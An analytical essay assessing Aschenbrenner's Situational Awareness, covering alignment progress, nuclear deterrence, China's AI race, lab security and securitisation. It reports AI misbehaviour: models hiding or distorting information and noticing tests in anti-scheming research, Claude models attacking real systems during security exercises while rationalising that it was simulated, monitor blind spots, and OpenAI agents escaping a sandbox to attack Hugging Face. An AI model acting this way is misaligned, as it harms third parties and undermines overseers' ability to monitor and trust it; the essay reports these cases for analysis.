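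Training against deception can greatly reduce the deception that researchers can see. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), joint work with Apollo, describes teaching two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. A few serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests. OpenAI later wrote that such awareness had already affected the results of alignment tests.

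### Failures during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic had at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models wrote that they thought everything was simulated.

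After a closer look, the company changed its view. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. For the most serious case, investigators reran the model from points in the record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model said more often that it might do harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

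The models did not try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that present models scheme. But an automated alignment researcher with the same flaws could do great damage without scheming. A system that explains away signs that it should stop could just as easily explain away signs that its safety method had failed, and then mistakenly report that the method had worked.

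Researchers can reduce these flaws in current models. In a simulated version of one incident, the model responsible for the worst case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also made biased reasoning less common. Anthropic is cautious about these comparisons because, in this test, the newer models correctly described their surroundings as simulated each time they did harm.

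The assessment's findings on detection are more worrying. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real, though other monitors would have caught it. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic took about seven months to find it. That is a long delay if, as Aschenbrenner forecasts, the entire transition to superintelligence might take less than a year.

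After the incidents, people could at least reconstruct what had happened, because they could understand what the models did and why it was wrong. The incidents provide no evidence about a system whose actions people can't understand.

### How the plan's conditions have held up

Aschenbrenner hoped that the first AGIs would still reason in readable English, and he suggested that labs treat giving this up as a line they should not cross. This advantage is already shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team has responded by working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It now puts more effort into research that could help within 6 to 18 months than into its old goal of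 fully understanding how the networks work, which Aschenbrenner had called a long shot.

He also wanted labs to delay training models on the outcomes of long tasks for as long as possible, because he thought it would probably produce undesirable long-term goals. Labs have since greatly expanded training that rewards outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues warn that labs can no longer expect safety training designed for chatbots to carry over as well as it once did.

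Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems and that carelessness could make the risks much worse, but he considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate for superintelligence. The 2026 findings fit both positions because they show that careful work reduced failures in models that people can still supervise.

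In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay is at least six weeks, about a quarter of the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought a developer might need. Leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so a lab that paused for six months on its own could lose its lead before finishing its safety work.

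## Whether the first country to superintelligence would dominate

Aschenbrenner wants a lead because it would give time for safety work, but he also thinks it would let one country overpower all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. His critics reply that nuclear deterrence would survive, that rivals would catch up, or that China, the main rival, is not racing in the way he describes.

### When a lead becomes decisive

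A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. An ordinary technological lead helps a country win wars or markets, but strong rivals can still refuse its demands. Even an enormous lead may not be decisive. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and about fourteen times its population, yet it can't safely invade and has failed to make Kim Jong Un stop building bombs. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale says a state has a decisive advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

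The argument for a decisive lead starts with the speed of automated research. If automation makes research ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the American government would use superintelligence to automate military research and get years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. The resulting weapons would still have to defeat the strongest nuclear deterrent a rival could build.

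Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, which showed how badly a modern army can beat an outdated one. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate by destroying an American city, so the war does not show whether a technological lead would be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes another route, in which superintelligence speeds up science and industry so much that the balance of power shifts without any "wonder weapon". James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that this would be decisive either, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND. Before nuclear weapons, he points out, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy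 relative to its enemies', but a state that can destroy its attacker's cities no longer needs to match the attacker's army or economy.

Fearon compares the old kind of great-power war to wrestling, where size and strength count most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer country can outbid a richer one if it cares more about what is at stake, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival.

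### Disarming a nuclear power

Suppose a country with superintelligence tries to disarm a rival that has submarines at sea, missile launchers on trucks, bombers and a warning system. The attacker must find all the weapons at the same time and destroy them before the rival's leaders can respond. Blinding the warning system first might gain time, but it would leave the weapons intact, and the blackout might alarm the rival. The attacker must then stop any weapons that survive the strike. Fearon describes countermeasures to each of these steps.

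| What the attacker must defeat | How superintelligence might help | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Find them with better sensors and data analysis | Add decoys, or base submarines in large inland lakes that antisubmarine forces can't reach |
| Mobile launchers and bombers | Track every one at the same moment | Add decoys, keep bombers in the air, and hide or bury spare weapons |
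| Command and communication systems | Break in through computer networks | Disconnect them from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
| Missiles in flight | Intercept nearly all of them | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggler |

States already respond this way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon also thinks a country that lost faith in its missiles could hide small nuclear devices inside its enemy's borders, since traffickers smuggle in huge volumes of drugs. That would preserve deterrence but risk accident or theft.

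The attacker also has to destroy almost every warhead. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. At 95%, about 15 survive. At 99%, about three survive, and the chance that none do is only 5%. To have an even chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a 99.77% chance of destroying each one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers one of the methods that Aschenbrenner has in mind, tiny drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and concludes that dozens of warheads might remain usable.

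Real warheads do not survive independently of one another, which could help either side. An attacker might miss one submarine carrying dozens of them, or might disable every launcher through one software flaw. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Rodriguez interviewed, consider a cyberattack the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a strike, but the networks connecting its leaders to their weapons are easier to attack. Fearon answers that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

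Fearon's best argument is that nobody can rehearse the attack. An engineer can test a sensor or a missile, but the whole operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker. Superintelligence might improve the simulations, but leaders could not tell whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that merging data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any possible computer.

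That doubt is enough for deterrence, even without proof that an attack would fail, because few leaders would risk their cities on an operation that might leave even three warheads intact. But leaders might trust a superintelligence's estimate more than Fearon expects if it had already been right about many other things that no one could check beforehand.

Timing is a bigger weakness in Fearon's argument. Most of the countermeasures work only if the defender has them in place before the attack. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, military technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to protect their deterrents, but an intelligence explosion would take that time away. Fearon accepts that the speed of a state's response would depend on its politics and organisation. A rival that did not know what its enemy had invented might not respond at all.

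Rendall and colleagues object more generally that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas speculating about how humans might defeat them. They also fault Fearon for treating a threat that is hard to conceive of as though it were improbable. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he argues that analysts can't draw sensible conclusions about policy if they may assume any power that physics allows. He adds that racing for such powers wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with them.

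A country might also decline to use a decisive advantage. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of the United States, which did not try to conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. Political and ethical constraints held it back, though it also had few bombs then. A rival would be unwise to count on the same restraint again.

### Whether the lead would last

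Sam Harsimony, a writer who answered the essay in 2024, called disabling nuclear weapons in time a pipe dream. He also thought other countries would catch up quickly, and that even a few years would be too short to build the hardware for a big military edge. Mowshowitz disagreed. He expected the effective lead to grow unless someone stole the model weights, and he doubted that the leader would need much time for construction. If superintelligence had really arrived, he thought a few months' lead was about 90% likely to be enough. He expected the leader to find some reliable way to disable nuclear weapons or defend against them, but admitted he could not say how.

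Whether a lead grows depends, like the intelligence explosion, on an unknown exponent r, which measures how much research improves software. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips and follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's software is twice as good when the follower starts. A year later, the leader's software is nearly twelve times as good as the follower's if r is 2, still twice as good if r is 1, and only a third better if r is 0.5. Harsimony's expectation fits the case where research gets harder faster than AI improves, and Mowshowitz's fits the case where progress keeps accelerating. If the leader also had more chips, its advantage would be larger at every value of r.

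Turning better software into a better army would be slow. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions, and the armed forces then have to learn to use it. These delays support Harsimony's argument, and they would slow the attacker as well as the defender. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no new factories. Fearon allows that a country might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it could fix its own software flaws while disabling its enemy's communications.

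Others argue, as Rendall and colleagues report, that a lead would disappear because spies would steal the technology. Aschenbrenner would agree that this could happen, and it is his main reason for wanting government security around the labs. The objection therefore weakens the case for racing only if good security is impossible. A country that stole a model would also need enough chips to run it, and would still be at a disadvantage if its rival could run ten times as many copies.

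### How close China is

Much of the urgency in Situational Awareness comes from Aschenbrenner's claim that China is a serious competitor. He wrote that once the Chinese Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, it would have a clear path to being competitive, at least until American labs greatly improved their security. He expected China to steal the algorithms and then use its skill at building power stations and other infrastructure to overtake the United States. Mowshowitz thought that unless the United States chose to stop for years, there was only about an even chance that any country would become a serious rival.

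So far Chinese companies have had fewer advanced chips than American ones and have invested much less. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes the difference partly to constraints on the Chinese industry and partly to Beijing's policy.

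At a debate that IT Brief covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who favours chip controls, quoted the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

Chinese companies can already answer users' requests on domestic chips, though. Since early 2025, Huawei's cloud service has run DeepSeek's models on Huawei's own Ascend chips. This is weaker evidence that Chinese companies can train models on such chips, because training requires a lab to make a very large number of chips work together for months.

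Chinese models are much closer to American ones in capability than the difference in spending would suggest. China produces the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and one estimate from 2026 puts DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen models three to six months behind the frontier. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can, and a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. During an intelligence explosion, the same delay would leave a much larger gap in capability because AI would be improving faster.

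### The forecast that open models would fade

Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall further and further behind. Leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, so he thought outsiders would have to rediscover each improvement themselves. Mowshowitz gave this forecast a 70% chance of being right. A public scorecard of six of Aschenbrenner's predictions marks three as on track, two as undecided and this one as wrong. The scorecard calls the forecast his clearest miss but concedes that readers seem to contest this verdict more than any other. Harris's follow-up in March 2026 named revenue as the clearest miss instead.

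In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gains much of the stronger model's ability without learning how the other lab achieved it or paying for that lab's failed experiments. Aschenbrenner may therefore have been right that the labs' secrets were valuable but wrong that competitors would need to know them.

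Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Some readers of the essay say China has no frontier labs, only companies that copy other people's models. Others reply that Chinese companies look far more competitive than they did in 2024, even after allowing for copying.

A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader, but it will struggle to get ahead, and it depends on the leader continuing to sell access. American labs already have stronger models that they have not released. If one of them withheld its automated researchers during an intelligence explosion, competitors could not copy them, and a gap of a few months could widen quickly. Until that happens, a gap of three to six months is too short for the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner's safety plan might require.

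### Whether China is racing

China could be close behind without trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2026 he and three co-authors traced who had spread the idea and what they wanted from it. One co-author, Yi-Ling Liu, summarised the findings in the Transformer article.

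American fears of falling behind China in AI date from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. Technology companies soon cited the threat from China to seek government money and oppose regulation. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy.

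Companies have used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first, while the American chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. It has also often been unclear what losing the race would mean. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts how officials who worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI later focused on China, fearing it would gain "unspecified advantages" if it reached AGI first.

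These histories are a good reason to distrust what companies with a stake in the issue say about China, but a claim that helps a company can still be true. Liu accepts that some of the people who warn about China sincerely believe it. The funding also doesn't all support one side. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of Transformer, also funded work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Liu lists among the institutions that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on the race.

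China's own plans are better evidence. Its main national AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry and prioritises the economy and an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that benefit a country as people adopt them and don't bring victory to whoever has them first. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

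Beijing's policy on chip imports also suggests that it does not see AGI as an urgent race. The United States has loosened its export controls to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Yet in early 2026 the Chinese government was discouraging and delaying those imports, which protected Huawei's market but deprived Chinese labs of computing power they needed. If Beijing expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would rule the world, it would presumably take every chip it could get. It might accept slower progress now if it were preparing for a longer contest and wanted a chip supply that Washington could not cut off later.

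Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and some Chinese officials and companies may want more than the plans include. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite reports that people in China are discussing superintelligence more. They also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States is already racing. Aschenbrenner's claim was about what China would do once its leaders took AGI seriously, so their current lack of urgency does not refute him.

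The Chinese state would struggle to hide a shift to pursuing AGI completely, because working on the scale that American labs think necessary would require gathering chips that are now spread among many companies and regions. The government had made no concerted move to gather them when Transformer published Liu's article in 2026.

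## What it means to call AI a national security matter

Many people in Washington now call AI a national security matter, whether or not they think China is racing for superintelligence. The phrase can mean three things: that AI companies hold secrets foreign governments want to steal, that AI gives the country with the best models power over its rivals, or that AI may endanger every country, including the one that builds it.

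These claims lead to different policies. A government worried about theft guards the labs, one worried about rivals tries to get ahead of them, and one worried about a shared danger tries to get everyone, itself included, to hold back. A person can accept any one of them without the others. Rob Bensinger, for example, wants labs to protect their secrets and thinks superintelligence threatens everyone, but he denies that any country could gain by building it soon. Aschenbrenner accepts all three claims but focuses mostly on the rivalry with China.

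### What a spy could take

A spy could steal either a finished model's weights or the knowledge of how to make a model. In a report on protecting weights, RAND (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who copied the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

A stolen research method, unlike stolen model weights, can't be run directly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model. But a thief with those resources can also use the method in every later model. A terrorist group or a poor country would therefore gain more from stolen weights, while a rival lab might benefit for longer from stolen methods.

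Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up a terabyte or more. If a lab's hardware limited outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, sending out one terabyte would take more than three years. At that rate, a two-page description of a training method would get out in under a second, and an engineer could also just remember it. The physicist Enrico Fermi's 1940 finding that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor was a military secret that could be stated in one sentence.

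In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that American labs' methods could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a six-month lead is equivalent to 1.7 times more computing power and a two-year lead to nine times more. A hundredfold advantage would take more than four years to build. His range therefore assumes that American labs are years ahead, or that they discover something much more important than an ordinary year's improvements.

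### Whether labs can stop a state

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The measures below are a small selection, and each level includes the measures from the levels before it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
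| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority attack by a leading state.

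Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concluded, though more tentatively, that some of the strongest measures for protecting research methods might be impossible without government involvement. They drew on a workshop with 20 experts, who thought even weak attackers could often succeed by exploiting people. An employee might give away a valuable idea at a conference or a party. The main defence is to divide up information so that few people know all of it, which makes it harder for researchers to work together.

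Aschenbrenner's critics often agree with him on security. Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed almost everything he wrote about it, and Bensinger says labs must make protecting their secrets a top priority. But Aschenbrenner wants to preserve an American lead, while Bensinger wants a worldwide halt, which would be harder to enforce if stolen models were running in many countries.

RAND's finding supports the need for government help, but not for a government project. Aschenbrenner moves quickly from one to the other, citing an unnamed security expert who thought that only something close to a government project could reduce China's chance of stealing the weights to below 10%. A government can vet a private company's staff, share intelligence and punish leaks without taking over the research. Government control also doesn't guarantee security, since Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes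 22 million security-clearance files stolen from the US government.

There is a good case for making security compulsory, though. Aschenbrenner points out that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown in its research for security loses ground to less careful competitors, even though the country would gain if every lab did the same. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a serious breach, so they spend too little on preventing one. A rule that applied to every lab would address both problems.

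### Lab security in 2026

Outsiders can only estimate how secure the labs are, because companies keep the details of their defences private. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think most may already have the basic protections. If so, security has improved since 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to important secrets and that Google DeepMind rated itself at the bottom of its own security scale. The labs could probably stop an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence agency.

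Better defences may arrive too late for Aschenbrenner's timetable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to protect frontier AI infrastructure from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because those take years to plan. If AI can do an AI researcher's job in 2027, a lab would have to either wait a year or two for this protection or go ahead with a model that China could copy. He warned in 2024 that labs would face this choice unless they began preparing at once.

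Waiting would also have a downside for safety. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research.

### Securing a nation or securing humanity

A government can protect AI labs without racing to develop AI. Whether it races depends partly on whether it thinks AI endangers the nation or everyone. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, helps explain why this distinction matters.

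According to the theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority persuades an audience that a threat could destroy something it values, usually its state. The audience then accepts measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial. A critic of Aschenbrenner gives the example of a power station near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station. But if a missile killed five people in the same country, bombing the launch site would become a serious option. Both threats are real and the pollution kills more people, so the number of deaths does not explain the difference.

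The theory describes some recent US policy well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models. Anthropic temporarily suspended access for every customer because it could not easily comply otherwise. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as a sign that decisions about access to AI are moving out of open politics. Earlier that month, an executive order had asked companies to let the government examine models that met a classified threshold before release. European regulators can also demand access to models, but under published rules. RUSI accepts that advanced AI deserves some security attention and objects mainly to a small group setting terms that nobody else can see.

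Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, applied the theory to dangers that could end civilisation. In *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020), he proposed a security policy that would protect humankind as a whole. In his later doctoral dissertation, which the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarises, he examined why states so often fail to deal with such dangers. He contrasted "humanity securitisation", in which governments fear the technology itself, with "national securitisation", in which they fear what a rival will do with it. Fear of the technology can lead great powers to restrain themselves together, but when they fear each other more, they put their own power first.

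Sears studied three cases: attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. Governments agreed on the convention but not on atomic energy. With only two completed cases, it is hard to tell whether national securitisation prevents agreement or only accompanies the failure to reach it. Sears thought the stability of the balance of power helped determine which view prevailed. Officials may talk about national survival because a rivalry is already bitter. If so, better arguments about humanity would change little.

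States can also use the protection of humanity as an excuse to exercise power. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that someone has to decide what humanity needs, and that dominant states may present their own interests as everyone's. Global emergency measures could also weaken ordinary politics everywhere. These risks are a practical problem for anyone who wants to halt AI worldwide, because some authority would have to inspect data centres, and weaker countries would want to know who controlled it.

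### Whether the warning creates the race

In July 2024, the critic who gave the power-station example used Sears's work to argue that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the dangerous world he claimed only to describe. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner's essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about AI's danger to humanity.

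The argument is that once officials believe the nation's survival depends on leading in AI, they can justify spending and secrecy that they could not justify before. They then act as if they are in a race, even if nobody is racing against them. Their rivals notice and respond, which makes the original warning look correct. Proposals to slow down or cooperate also start to sound like surrender.

An obvious reply is that describing a real threat does not create it. If China would pursue superintelligence regardless of what Americans said, keeping quiet would only leave the United States unprepared. One reader answered similar complaints by saying that Aschenbrenner had made factual claims, and that people who thought them wrong should explain why.

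But a warning can be reasonable and still lead a government to act in ways that the people who gave it regret. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. Germany failed to build one, but the American programme continued. Late in life Einstein called signing the letter his biggest regret, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks.

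Talk of an AI race dates from 2017, so Aschenbrenner's essay cannot have started it, but the essay may have helped the idea spread. By February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but nobody has shown that he got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

The critic also suggested that AGI might be so expensive that only a government fearing for the nation's survival would pay for it, in which case it would arrive much later without such fears. Events have since weakened this argument. Private companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in pursuit of profit, and progress has accelerated without a government project.

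The critic is more convincing about what would happen after a country got ahead. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use its advantage to slow down and work on safety. But during the Cold War, American officials believed they were behind in a "missile gap" that did not exist. People who have spent years hearing that second place means destruction may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the same people fearing China enough to build The Project, then coming to fear the technology more than they fear China when they seem close to winning.

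The critic also wrote that national securitisation was dangerous "definitionally", because Sears counts failure to deal with the threat as part of what he calls macrosecuritisation failure. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and the critic conceded that the wording was poor. The same reader was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side because Republicans seemed likely to dismiss AI safety as a left-wing cause, and national security officials might be the only people they would listen to. The critic replied that pessimism about global cooperation was no reason to back a strategy with such a bad record, and that better computer security and limits on sharing model weights could still go through ordinary politics.

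### A prize or a doomsday device

Bensinger objects to treating superintelligence as a technology that gives its owner a military or economic advantage, though not to calling it a national security matter. He compares it to a doomsday device because he thinks that once anyone starts building it, a mistake will eventually destroy them and everyone else. He concludes that a country should want nobody, including itself, to have it. He thinks superintelligence might become more than a doomsday device if it were 50 or 150 years away and people understood what they were doing, but not if it is 5 to 15 years away.

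Whether racing makes sense depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone and how likely a rival is to build it anyway. Suppose the danger is the same whoever builds it, and the United States would certainly win any race it entered.

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Chance that a rival builds it if the US does not | Risk of catastrophe if the US races | Risk if the US holds back |
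|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 15% |

In the first case, holding back barely reduces the danger and leaves an 85.5% chance that the rival gets a working superintelligence. In the second, racing more than triples the danger, and holding back leaves only a 15% chance that the rival succeeds. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree that AI could be catastrophic can disagree about racing. Some expect a rival to go ahead regardless, while Bensinger thinks China shows little interest in AGI and would be more worried about losing a race than excited by the chance of winning.

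Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes both dangers seriously. She considers it essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but she wants the leaders of any government project to be able to abandon the race if evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons fit all three meanings of a national security matter. Spies stole their secrets, the weapons gave their owners power, and a war fought with them could ruin every country. So people can agree that AI is like the bomb but mean quite different things. War on the Rocks tests the comparison on more specific points, including who can decide to use the technology, how people keep it under control and how widely its makers distribute it.

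In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of AI companies have similar personal power over whether to release a model, though any harm comes later, from how people use it. War on the Rocks describes a major difference in accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors.

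This contrast is a little too favourable to the nuclear system, because impeachment would take far longer than a missile launch. It also overstates how free company heads were by summer 2026, after the government had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Still, the article gives good grounds for outside oversight of decisions to release AI models. It gives less support for handing those decisions to one president, since many Americans already dislike the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

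The comparison is weaker on control. "Surety", the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its command, involves preventing theft, accidents and unauthorised launches. AI agents can also find ways out of the systems meant to contain them, which a warhead cannot do. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to have no internet access. The agents set up their own message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found a weakness that let them reach the internet. They then attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task.

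A lab therefore has to keep intruders out and contain its own models. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so a lab could meet a high one and still fail to contain its agents. Some measures help with both problems. For example, Aschenbrenner wants a network with no physical connection to the internet, which would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly on distribution. Governments keep warheads in a few guarded places, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run as many copies as their chips allow, which isn't possible with a stolen warhead. War on the Rocks argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts say, companies should guard them as strictly as nuclear weapons, though it doubts that this is possible.

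Strict secrecy would also prevent some defensive uses of AI that have no equivalent for a warhead. Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group so that its members could find and repair weaknesses in their own computer systems. If the company had kept the model to itself, those defenders could not have used it to prepare for attackers with similar AI.

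## Racing, deterrence and agreements to stop

If superintelligence would let one country overpower the rest, a government could try to build it first, threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt, or agree with its rivals that nobody will build it. Aschenbrenner recommends racing and ranks agreements last. Many of his critics think a race would cause the disasters he wants to avoid, but they disagree about whether threats or treaties could prevent a race.

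### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most direct argument against racing, because it accepts the two assumptions on which the case for racing depends. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. The case for racing needs both, because a country could accept coming second if superintelligence gave no such advantage, and it would have no one to race against if other governments did not understand the importance of superintelligence.

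If both beliefs are true and the United States starts a project, China would know that its nuclear weapons will stop protecting it once the project succeeds. It would then have a reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles aimed at data centres and chip factories. An attack would risk nuclear war, but Chinese leaders might think they could keep the fighting limited, and might prefer that risk to permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

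China would not attack the American project if it did not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but spies and satellites would probably detect the electricity use, the chips and the researchers. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race was very close. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's safety plan, because a lead long enough to let the United States slow down would also convince China that it was losing.

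Security at the labs creates a similar problem. Stopping Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect the American lead, but it would also take away China's main peaceful way of keeping up and give it more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if the case for racing is right, though they take no position on how likely this is in general. To defeat every army and every rival AI, a system would have to improve too fast for anyone to respond, so its developers would also have little time to learn how to control it. Nobody could defeat the system if they failed. Even if they succeeded, the few people in command would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

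The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a country has no reason to race against a rival that hasn't recognized AGI's importance. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to take AGI seriously eventually, so he sees value in a head start even if they don't yet. The danger of war then depends on whether they recognize its importance while they can still respond.

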